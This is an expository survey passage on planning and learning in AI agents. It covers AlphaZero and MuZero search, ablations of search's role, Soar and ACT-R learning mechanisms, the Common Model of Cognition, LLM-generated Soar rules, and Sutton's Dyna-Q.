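In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started from random weights and gave the program only the rules. They trained *p* to match the share of search effort spent on each move, and *v* to match the final result. They used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

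In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish evaluated positions with human-designed features and searched 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000. The match showed that a better evaluation could make up for a search almost 900 times smaller, although it was not a controlled test of search against evaluation because the programs ran on very different hardware.

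Silver and colleagues also beat leading programs in shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same algorithm, but they trained a separate network for each game. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's architecture and learning method are general, but what each network learns is specific to one game.

### MuZero: learning the model too

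AlphaZero's search still depends on a perfect simulator of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three connected neural networks.

The encoder *h* turns recent observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers that serves as the hidden state:

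*s*⁰ = *h*( *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ )

The dynamics network *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The superscript *k* counts imagined steps:

*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*( *s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ )

The prediction network *f* estimates the policy and value at each hidden state:

*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*( *s*ᵏ )

MuZero is an application of value equivalence because its hidden states only have to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies. They don't have to describe the actual board.

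The tree search runs many simulations, each starting from *s*⁰. At every step it follows the action with the highest total of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / ( 1 + *N*(*s*, *a*) )

*Q* is the average value found so far after taking the action, and *P* is the probability the policy assigns to it. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the action, *N*(*s*) is the total for all actions from that state, and *c* is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, *g* and *f* evaluate the result, and the search updates the averages along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

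Suppose MuZero is choosing between two moves in Go, and its policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. The early simulations mostly follow A. But the positions after A turn out to have an average value of 0.5, and those after B 0.6, where 1 is a certain win. As the counts grow, the second term of the formula shrinks and the difference in value matters more. After 800 simulations, about 73% have gone to B, if we ignore a step in which MuZero rescales the values. MuZero then picks a move at random in proportion to these shares, so it will probably play B.

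MuZero stores the game, along with the search's shares of 0.27 and 0.73. During training, it compares its predictions with what happened, using the loss function

*l*ₜ(θ) = Σ [ *l*ʳ( *u*ₜ₊ₖ, *r*ₜᵏ ) + *l*ᵛ( *z*ₜ₊ₖ, *v*ₜᵏ ) + *l*ᵖ( *π*ₜ₊ₖ, *p*ₜᵏ ) ] + *c*‖θ‖²

The sum runs from *k* = 0 to 5, so the model has to predict up to five moves ahead, given the moves that MuZero played. The first three terms compare the predicted reward *r* with the observed reward *u*, the predicted value *v* with a target *z*, and the policy *p* with the search's shares *π*. The last term, scaled by a constant *c*, discourages large weights θ. In board games, *z* is the final result. In Atari games, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows.

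For the Go position, the policy term is −0.27 ln *p*(A) − 0.73 ln *p*(B). It starts at 0.98 and falls to its minimum of 0.58 when the policy matches the search. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B as the favourite and can examine the replies to B more closely. If it finds a strong reply, the shares shift back towards A, and training moves the policy in the same direction. Correcting the policy in this way lets the next search use its simulations better.

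MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go without knowing the rules. It also beat R2D2, the best previous Atari program, which did not use a world model, in 42 of 57 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much the trained program improved with more search time. In Go it kept improving up to about 10 seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari the gains were smaller and stopped at around 100 simulations. It played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy directly.

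A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, searches positions from stored games again with its latest network, a form of background planning. It used a hundredth as many video frames as the standard version and still had a median score about seven times that of human testers.

### What the search contributes

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose moves while gathering data, and to choose moves in final play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these uses on eight tasks:

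- Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games.
- Minipacman is a simpler Ms. Pacman with a new maze for each game.
- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- 9x9 Go is Go on a small board.
- Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid are simulated bodies that have to swing up and balance, run, and stand.

Scores are normalized so that an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100. The "One-Step" variant looks only one step ahead to set its targets and never uses search to act.

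| Variant | Deep search for targets | Search for gathering data | Search in final play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. A network that had trained with search but played without it reached 90.3. The scores for individual tasks vary much more than the medians suggest:

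| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| 9x9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |

Search in final play improved results strongly only in Acrobot and 9x9 Go. In Go, it raised the share of games won against Pachi, a program that plays at strong amateur level, from 40% to 72%. In Sokoban, where planning might seem essential, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 85% to 97%.

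The search often did not need to be deep. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, and deeper trees worsened performance in Minipacman. Raising the number of simulations in final play to 625 put the median score 4.7 points below the standard program's. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, extra simulations added only about 2 points.

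They also tried breadth-first search, which examines every action without guidance from the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. The value function was probably unreliable for moves that the policy rarely made, and the search kept choosing moves with overestimated values, an error that a perfect world model could not correct.

Another experiment tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations. Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes played in new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with the real simulator helped more, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze.

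These results may mean that planning at decision time matters less than its supporters assume. They may also mean, as Hamrick and colleagues suggest, that many popular test tasks demand little planning. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because seven of the eight tasks are single-player and the agents mostly trained and played under the same conditions.

### A model that depends on its policy

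In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined MuZero's learned model. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards well over a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour. Its errors grew over longer sequences and were largest for actions the agent was unlikely to take.

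This limits what planning can find. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. If the model gives a good plan a low score, searching for longer will not help the agent find it.

To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and gave every action the same initial probability. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked partly, but far less well than search with the true model. Restoring the policy helped because it kept the search among actions the model could predict. Even then, planning in Breakout without the value network did no better than following the policy directly.

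MuZero's parts are therefore distinct but hard to reuse separately. An engineer can replace AlphaZero's simulator with another correct implementation of the rules. But MuZero's model is accurate mainly for the behaviour of the policy trained alongside it, so a new planner that chooses different actions could lead to situations the model predicts badly.

### Trading search for training

If training can absorb the results of search, a developer can choose how to divide computing power between training and search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in AlphaZero-style programs for the board game Hex. With ten times as much computing in training, a program could play at the same strength using about one-fifteenth as much search. Because a program is trained once but searches at every move, heavy training makes most sense for one that will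 play a great deal.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed search from play entirely in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained a network of 270 million parameters on ten million games, using Stockfish's estimates of how good each move was. The network scores each legal move and plays the best one. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs. Stockfish uses search to make its estimates, so the search had taken place before training. The network also remained weaker than Stockfish.

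Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2025) returned to search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a language model to predict the results of moves and the values of positions. In one version, a separate program used these predictions to run a tree search. In another, the model wrote out a search tree as text before choosing its move. Both versions still played better than the same model without search. Because a strong policy reduces the need for search, the system reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a conventional chess program.

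### What fixed rules leave out

Games are good for experiments of this kind because, unlike most real tasks, they let a researcher train the same agent many times, remove one use of search and measure the difference exactly.

Games also make it easy to gather large amounts of experience. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Even the 200 million frames used by MuZero Reanalyze equal about 39 days of play. A parcel robot could not spend that long learning through collisions with walls, and it would learn about only one building.

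The rewards are usually frequent and clear too. MuZero could fail entirely when they were rare. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long stretches between rewards, while human testers averaged 4,753. Search produced no useful training targets because the agent had almost never seen a reward.

MuZero's dynamics network predicts a single outcome for each action, so it cannot represent a lift that takes one minute on some trips and seven on others. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to future work. Their method also does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

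AlphaZero and MuZero play with fixed weights, so they do not learn from an opponent during a game. If the rules changed, AlphaZero's search would follow the new rules as soon as someone updated its simulator, although its evaluation would still reflect the old game. MuZero would keep planning by the old rules until it had trained on the new ones.

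## Soar and ACT-R: learning from the decision cycle

Unlike AlphaZero and MuZero, Soar can learn in the middle of a task. When it lacks the knowledge to choose its next step, it works out an answer and stores the result as a rule, which it can use immediately. ACT-R also grew out of production systems, but it learns mostly by slightly adjusting stored numbers whenever it uses a fact or receives a reward.

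### Soar's decision cycle

In Soar, the agent chooses between operators, which are things it could do next, such as moving a block, turning a robot left or looking up a fact. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that Soar divides the knowledge about an operator among several rules. Some propose the operator, some evaluate it and others apply it. Soar fires all the matching rules in parallel and chooses between the operators they propose, whereas many other rule-based systems choose a single rule to fire.

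Each decision has five phases:

1. Input: Soar adds new information from the senses and from long-term memory to working memory.
2. Elaboration: rules describe the situation further, propose operators and evaluate them. One rule might work out that an object no more than 8 inches away is close enough to pick up.
3. Selection: a fixed procedure reads the evaluations, called preferences, and chooses one operator.
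4. Application: rules for the chosen operator change working memory or create a command for the motors.
5. Output: Soar sends out the commands, and the cycle starts again.

A preference can mark one operator as better than another, mark an operator as the best or worst available, or reject an operator. It can also be a number that estimates future reward. Proposals and preferences last only while the conditions that triggered them hold. If a rule proposes moving forward when the path is clear, the proposal disappears as soon as an obstacle comes into range.

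The selection procedure itself never learns. Soar improves its decisions by changing the rules that supply the proposals and preferences.

### Impasses and chunking

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, when they propose several without showing which is best, or when the agent selects an operator that no rule can carry out. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate area of working memory for solving the problem. The agent runs the same decision cycle there and can plan ahead, search its memories or ask a person for help. An impasse inside a substate creates another substate below it. Some other architectures, including CLARION, have a separate module for this kind of reasoning.

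When a substate produces a result, Soar can turn the reasoning into a new rule, called a chunk. It traces back through the rules that led to the result to find the facts they depended on from outside the substate. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism, and for years it was the only one Soar had.

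Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, stand separately on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent has a rule that proposes moving a block onto the one below it in the tower if nothing is on top of either. It can simulate the effect of a move, and it treats covering a block that still has to move as a mistake. It has no rule about which move to make first.

1. The agent's rule proposes "A onto B" and "B onto C". No preference separates them, so there is an impasse.
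2. In the substate, the agent imagines moving A onto B. A would then cover B, which still has to go onto C, so the agent rejects the move.
3. Only "B onto C" remains and the impasse ends. The agent makes that move and then puts A onto B.
4. Soar traces the rejection back to two facts: the move would have put a block on B, and B was not yet in its place. It replaces the particular blocks with variables and stores the rule "If an operator would put block *x* on block *y*, and *y* still has to go onto another block, reject the operator."

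On the second attempt, the new rule rejects "A onto B" during elaboration, so the agent builds the tower without an impasse or imagined moves. The rule also works for taller towers. If block D has to go on top of A, the rule rejects "D onto A" until A is in place.

In this example, Soar does decision-time planning in the substate, and chunking saves the result. AlphaZero also saves the results of its search, but gradually over many games, while Soar can use a chunk after a single impasse.

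Chunking made the blocks agent faster but gave it no new knowledge, because the agent could already have worked out everything in the new rule. A chunk can contain new knowledge if the substate used outside information, such as a person's advice. According to Laird, the current version of chunking ensures that a rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. So if the agent is mistaken about what a move does, the chunk will preserve the mistake. Soar does not learn chunks from substate decisions that relied on numeric preferences, because chunking requires reasoning that would give the same result every time.

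### Soar's reinforcement learning and newer memories

Later versions of Soar added reinforcement learning. Some evaluation rules give an operator a number that estimates the future reward from choosing it in a particular situation. After applying the operator, Soar moves this number towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next operator. A robot could use this method to learn how fast to approach an object from different distances and angles.

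These numbers affect a decision only if the other preferences don't settle it. A designer can write a rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and the robot can then learn by trial and error among the remaining moves. Chunking can also create the numeric rules, with starting values taken from planning, and the robot can then correct those values through experience.

Soar originally kept all its long-term knowledge in rules, but it now has two other long-term memories. One of these, semantic memory, holds facts, like the map of a building. The agent retrieves a fact by giving a partial description, such as "a room with a bin in it". Keeping these facts out of working memory saves time, because Soar takes longer to match its rules as working memory grows. Soar doesn't fill semantic memory automatically, so the agent has to store each fact deliberately or start with a prepared collection.

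Soar's episodic memory records the agent's experience by automatically storing a snapshot of the main contents of working memory at the end of every decision. The parcel robot could use these snapshots to recall where it last saw a trolley or to replay the events that led to a wrong turn.

Researchers have also built agents that use stored episodes to learn what their actions do, which gives them a world model for planning. However, this learning depends on how the agent is programmed. Laird lists learning to predict changes in the environment and the effects of actions among the abilities that the architecture itself still lacks.

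### How ACT-R chooses rules and facts

ACT-R's main purpose is to model human behaviour. It has modules for vision, movement, goals and long-term facts, among others. Each module exchanges information through a buffer with room for a single structured item, and the buffers together make up working memory. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that this limit forces ACT-R models to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieving them. Soar has no such limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but also makes Soar less likely to reproduce human lapses of short-term memory.

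Production rules compete to act on the buffers, and only one fires at a time. Each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (West, Eckler and colleagues, 2023) traces this figure to successful models of human reaction times and of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. If several rules match, ACT-R adds random noise to each rule's utility, a learned number, and fires the rule with the highest total.

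A rule can request a fact from long-term memory. Several facts may match the request, and ACT-R favours those that the model has used often and recently. It measures this with base-level activation:

*B* = ln( Σ *t*ⱼ^(−*d*) )

The sum has one term for each past use of the fact, where *t*ⱼ is the number of seconds since that use and *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5. If the model used a fact 10 and 100 seconds ago, the terms are 10^(−0.5) = 0.316 and 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. The activation is ln(0.316 + 0.1), or about −0.88.

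If the model now uses the fact again, the fact's activation will be about 0.34 one second later. In ACT-R, retrieval time is proportional to *e* raised to the power of minus the activation, so, other things being equal, the model would retrieve the fact in less than a third of the time.

ACT-R divides extra activation among the facts connected to the contents of its buffers. This explains the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a sentence such as "A hippie is in the park" if they have also learned other sentences about hippies or parks. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, describe models of this effect in both Soar and ACT-R. ACT-R's activation mechanism produces the delay, but the modellers had to add it to the Soar version by requiring extra decision cycles when several memories matched.

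ACT-R also learns which rules to prefer. When a reward arrives, it updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward:

*U*ₙ = *U*ₙ₋₁ + α ( *R*ₙ − *U*ₙ₋₁ )

*R*ₙ is the reward minus the number of seconds between the rule's firing and the reward. The learning rate α is often 0.2. Suppose two rival rules each have a utility of 5, and success is worth 10. On one attempt the first rule leads to success in 2 seconds, so *R* is 8 and its utility rises to 5.6. On another the second rule takes 6 seconds, so *R* is 4 and its utility falls to 4.8. The model will now tend to choose the faster rule. Langley and colleagues describe an older version of ACT-R in which utility was the value of the goal times the rule's chance of success, minus the rule's expected cost.

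ACT-R can also create a rule by merging two that fire one after the other. Suppose one rule requests the capital of France from memory and the next gives the answer. The merged rule answers "Paris" without retrieving it from memory. This rule starts with a low utility, which ACT-R raises each time it creates the same rule again, so it replaces the original pair only after enough repetitions.

### What sets off learning

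The mechanisms in the two architectures respond to different events:

| Mechanism | What sets it off | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Soar: chunking | A substate produces a result | A new rule |
| Soar: reinforcement learning | The agent applies an operator | Estimates of future reward |
| Soar: episodic memory | A decision ends | A new snapshot |
| ACT-R: activation | The model uses a fact | How easily it can retrieve that fact |
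| ACT-R: utility | A reward arrives | Preferences among recently used rules |
| ACT-R: merging rules | Two rules fire in sequence | A new rule |

Chunking depends on a failure to decide, so it cannot correct an agent that makes a wrong choice without getting stuck. If the blocks agent had started with a rule that preferred "A onto B", the two moves would not have tied, and there would have been no substate in which to notice the problem. Learning from reward can correct such a choice, but it usually takes many attempts, and someone has to define the reward. Laird points out that agents often compute their rewards with rules, so a new kind of task may need new reward rules.

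Soar can use a chunk the first time its conditions match again, which is useful for an artificial agent but unlike how people learn through practice. Researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to modify it so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

In both architectures, the agent's rules cannot read or directly change the numbers that learning adjusts. For example, an ACT-R model cannot read a fact's activation. It can only time the retrieval, or rehearse the fact to raise its activation. Laird suggests that letting rules read such numbers could give an agent a sense of how reliable a memory is. He is more doubtful about letting rules change them, because this would interfere with learning.

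### Expensive chunks

A chunk reduces the number of steps in a task, but Soar has to keep checking whether the chunk's conditions match. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, found that some chunks took so long to check that learning slowed the agent down. They compared eight tasks before and after chunking. In the last column, a number below 1 means total time spent matching rules increased.

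| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.04 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.22 |
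| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.27 |

The first four tasks were the only ones with expensive chunks among the several dozen that researchers had tried in Soar. The problem was uncommon, but while it existed, nobody could guarantee that learning would not slow an agent down.

The grid task shows how a learned rule can take more work to match than the original search took. The agent has to travel between two points four steps apart, and each point has four neighbours. While solving the problem, it considers four neighbours at each step, or 16 in total. It then learns a chunk that matches any chain of four connections between a starting point and a destination. Soar's matching process finds every way of satisfying a rule's conditions and cannot use the hints that guided the original search, so it builds 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial paths to check this one rule. In the worst case,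 the work grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

Tambe and colleagues considered several remedies. Checking rule conditions in a better order made the slow tasks two to three times faster per action, but finding the best order for one rule could take an hour. Other researchers had built systems that estimated the benefits and drawbacks of each learned rule and discarded the poor ones. Tambe and colleagues rejected this for Soar, partly because a fixed procedure would sometimes give the wrong result and the agent could not override it. They rejected a time limit on matching for a similar reason, since it might, at a critical moment, block a rule that controls an external device.

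Their solution was to restrict how agents represent facts, so that each attribute has only one value. In the grid, a point now has one neighbour for each of "up", "down", "left" and "right", instead of four values for "connected". A chunk then describes one route, such as up, right, up, right, and needs four partial matches instead of 340.

The drawback is that each chunk is less general, so the agent needs 25 of them to cover the same cases as the original one, which brings the total to 100 partial matches. The reduction in matches grows quickly with path length. For paths of ten steps, the restricted chunks need about 1,200 partial matches in total, compared with about 1.4 million for the single general chunk.

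The restriction also worked in the eight-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles. With the original representation, chunking increased the running time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds. With the restricted one, it cut the time from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, although the agent had to learn 86 chunks instead of 11. Tambe and colleagues chose the extra practice problems by hand to fill the gaps, so an agent without that help might take longer to reach the same coverage.

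*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* notes that several other methods reduced the computation learned rules needed, but could not guarantee that a rule would need less than the problem-solving it replaced. Restricting the representation limits the computation needed for every rule, including those written by hand. But Soar still allows attributes with several values, so programmers have to avoid the computationally demanding cases themselves. Soar can now forget learned rules that it rarely uses, but this does not remove a demanding rule that the agent uses often.

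### TacAir-Soar and the supply of knowledge

TacAir-Soar, a system of simulated military pilots, tested Soar on a much larger task. In October 1997 it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 97, a continuous 48-hour simulated military exercise. The simulated pilots worked in real time, coordinated with people and with each other, and accepted new orders during a flight.

The developers had written more than 5,000 rules for TacAir-Soar by hand, using information from military experts. The exercise therefore showed that Soar's decision cycle could handle a large body of knowledge under time pressure, but provided little evidence that a Soar agent could acquire such knowledge by itself.

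Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, criticise cognitive architectures for usually relying on small collections of knowledge built for one purpose. Laird reports that Soar's memories have held millions of rules, facts and episodes while the agent still responded in real time, so storage capacity is not the obstacle. But he agrees that Soar agents lack common sense, and considers it an open question whether they only need more knowledge or whether the architecture cannot represent and learn it properly.

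### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a summary of what ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. They first called it a standard model of the mind, but researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. It is separate from the "common model" of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton.

The Common Model has five components:

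- Perception turns information from the senses into items in working memory.
- Working memory holds the current situation and goals, and connects the other components.
- Declarative memory stores long-term facts and experiences.
- Procedural memory stores skills and selects one action per cycle.
- The motor component carries out actions in the world.

Learning can change the contents of the two long-term memories but not the components or their connections. Planning and other complex thought come from long sequences of simple cycles, not from a separate planner.

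Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model of Cognition in 2021 with brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. Ororbia and Kelly (2021) report in *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* that the patterns of activity across brain areas were consistent with the model's components and connections. According to Ganeriwala and colleagues, Stocco's team assigned each component to a brain region and estimated how activity in one region influenced activity in another. The Common Model explained the data far better than any of the several alternative arrangements they compared it with.

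This is evidence about how information flows between large regions of the brain. The result depends on which alternatives Stocco's team included and which region they assigned to each component, so an untested arrangement could do better. It gives no reason to prefer Soar to ACT-R, because both fit the Common Model. It also doesn't show that the brain uses if-then rules, because a system like the one Ororbia and Kelly propose, with all five components built from neural networks and memories of numerical vectors, could have the same overall connections. The scans can't show whether an artificial agent would perform better with this division.

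### Language models that write rules

Writing rules by hand takes so much work that some researchers use language models to do it. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes Soar rules from a description in ordinary English. One language model drafts the rules using reference material about Soar. Soar runs them, and a language model then reads the record of the run and suggests improvements. The system repeats the process and saves its best rules as examples for later attempts.

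Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 100 water-jug problems, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. They counted a run as a failure if it passed 500,000 decision cycles. The shortest possible solutions averaged 8 cycles.

| Source of the rules | Problems solved | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules written by hand | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one example | 55% | 20,344 |
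| Qwen-Max, given one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14.1 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 15.8 |

The difference in decision cycles is large, but it does not show that language models write better rules than experts. The handwritten rules were deliberately simple. They solved every problem outside the hardest group, though often slowly, and an experienced Soar programmer could have written rules that searched less. NL2GenSym also needed the handwritten rules as its first example, because the language models produced no working rules without an example. The success rate measures whether the system could write rules for each problem, not whether those rules would solve other problems.

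Feedback from Soar was essential. When Yuan and colleagues removed the model that reviewed each run, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the average number of cycles rose to more than 1,000 times the minimum. The language models are a learning component outside Soar that changes its rules between runs but leaves its decision procedure the same.

In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between the two architectures. They made six attempts in each direction with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both much weaker than the models of 2026. The first drafts had syntax error rates of 67% for translations into Soar and 72% for translations into ACT-R. Every attempt eventually produced a working program, after an average of two to three rounds of correction by people who knew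 the architectures. Translating into ACT-R was difficult partly because Soar creates substates automatically, while an ACT-R program needs explicit rules to do this.

Language models could also supply knowledge while the agent is running. West and colleagues propose connecting neural networks to the Common Model's modules. Small sets of rules would choose which of the networks' predictions enter working memory. The central rules would still choose the agent's actions, but they could draw on much broader knowledge than anyone has written into Soar or ACT-R by hand.

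## Sutton's Dyna and OaK: planning as another form of learning

Soar plans only when its rules fail to settle a decision. Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton developed at GTE Laboratories, plans continually in the time left over from acting. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, presented a simple agent that learns by trial and error, learns a world model, and plans routes with that model while still learning it. The agent plans by simulating single moves, and it learns from them with the same rule it uses for real moves. Planning updates the agent's stored estimates, which the agent can then quickly look up to make a decision.

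### How Dyna-Q works

The best-known version, Dyna-Q, stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action. This is its estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. When an action brings reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the agent makes the update

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state, α sets the size of the change, and γ discounts later rewards. The rule is called Q-learning, and Chris Watkins proposed it in 1989. Dyna-Q uses it twice in each cycle:

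1. The agent takes the action with the highest *Q* in its current state, or occasionally a random one.
2. It observes the reward and the new state.
3. It updates *Q* for that state and action.
4. It records the result in its world model.
5. It picks a state and action at random from those it has tried before, looks up the result in the model, and updates *Q* as if the move had just happened. It does this *n* times.

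*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, tests Dyna-Q in a maze of 47 squares. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for any other move, and then returns to the start for another episode. The first episode took about 1,700 moves for every agent. After that, the number of planning steps made a large difference:

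| Planning steps per real step | Episodes needed to reach near-optimal performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | 3 |

The difference comes from how quickly the reward affects the estimates for earlier moves. All the estimates start at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. When the agent first reaches the goal, *Q* for the final move rises to 0.1. The estimate for the move before it is still zero, and an agent that doesn't plan has to make that move again before it can raise the estimate to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. Each episode therefore adds only about one more step to the known route. A planning agent can make the same correction from its model while it is elsewhere in the maze. Halfway through the second episode, the agent with 50 planning steps was still wandering near the start, but it had already worked out good moves for much of the maze.

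The table measures experience but not computation. With 50 planning steps, the agent makes 51 updates for every move, which is worthwhile for a robot that moves slowly but not where real experience is easy to gather. The agent without planning is also a weak baseline. *n-step Bootstrapping*, another chapter of the textbook, shows how a method that uses the last ten moves can credit all ten as soon as the reward arrives. According to the textbook, such a method would do better in the maze than the one-step rule.

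The maze also made modelling easy because the same move from the same position always had the same result. Dyna-Q's model was therefore a table of what happened last time, and planning amounted to replaying those results. A robot that sees the world through a camera never meets exactly the same state twice, so its model has to generalise to new states, and its predictions can be wrong.

Choosing imagined moves at random wastes most of them. At the start of the second episode, only one move has a value above zero, so only updates to that move or to moves leading to it can change anything. A refinement called prioritized sweeping starts with the estimates that would change most and works backwards from them. According to the textbook, this often finds the best solution in maze tasks 5 to 10 times faster.

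### When the world changes

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* summarizes the early Dyna results, including two experiments in which the maze changed after the agent had learned it. In one, a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer route opened. Dyna-Q kept running into the barrier, corrected its model and found the longer route after about 800 more steps.

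The other experiment opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route in place. Ordinary Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. The old route still worked, so the agent saw nothing that contradicted its model, and more planning only strengthened its preference for that route. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem, because each agent's choices keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

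Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the reward for imagined moves that the agent has not tried for a long time. If the agent last tried a move τ steps ago, planning replaces the reward *r* with *r* + κ√τ. With κ at 0.01, a move untried for 900 steps gets a bonus of 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Planning then passes the bonus back along the route, so the agent will cross the maze to test a neglected corner. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, though, it collected slightly less reward than it could have, because it kept checking for changes that hadn't happened. In a maze that never changed, it would eventually fall behind ordinary Dyna-Q.

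Sutton listed the limitations of these small demonstrations. The agent always knew exactly where it was, and the maze was small enough for it to explore every square and store them all in a table.

### The common model of the intelligent agent

More than thirty years later, in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) proposed a general model of an agent with much the same parts. He drew on psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience and included only what many of them already agree on, so the model has nothing specific to vision, physical objects or language. Its four components are perception, a reactive policy, a value function and a transition model.

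Perception uses the latest observation and action to update the agent's summary of events, called the subjective state. The parcel robot's subjective state might be "in the lobby, carrying a parcel for the third floor, lift door closed".

The state is "subjective" because it depends on what the agent has observed and may not match how the world works. It is the interface between the components, since perception produces it and the other three take it as input. Examples include the position estimate from a Kalman filter and the activity inside a neural network with memory.

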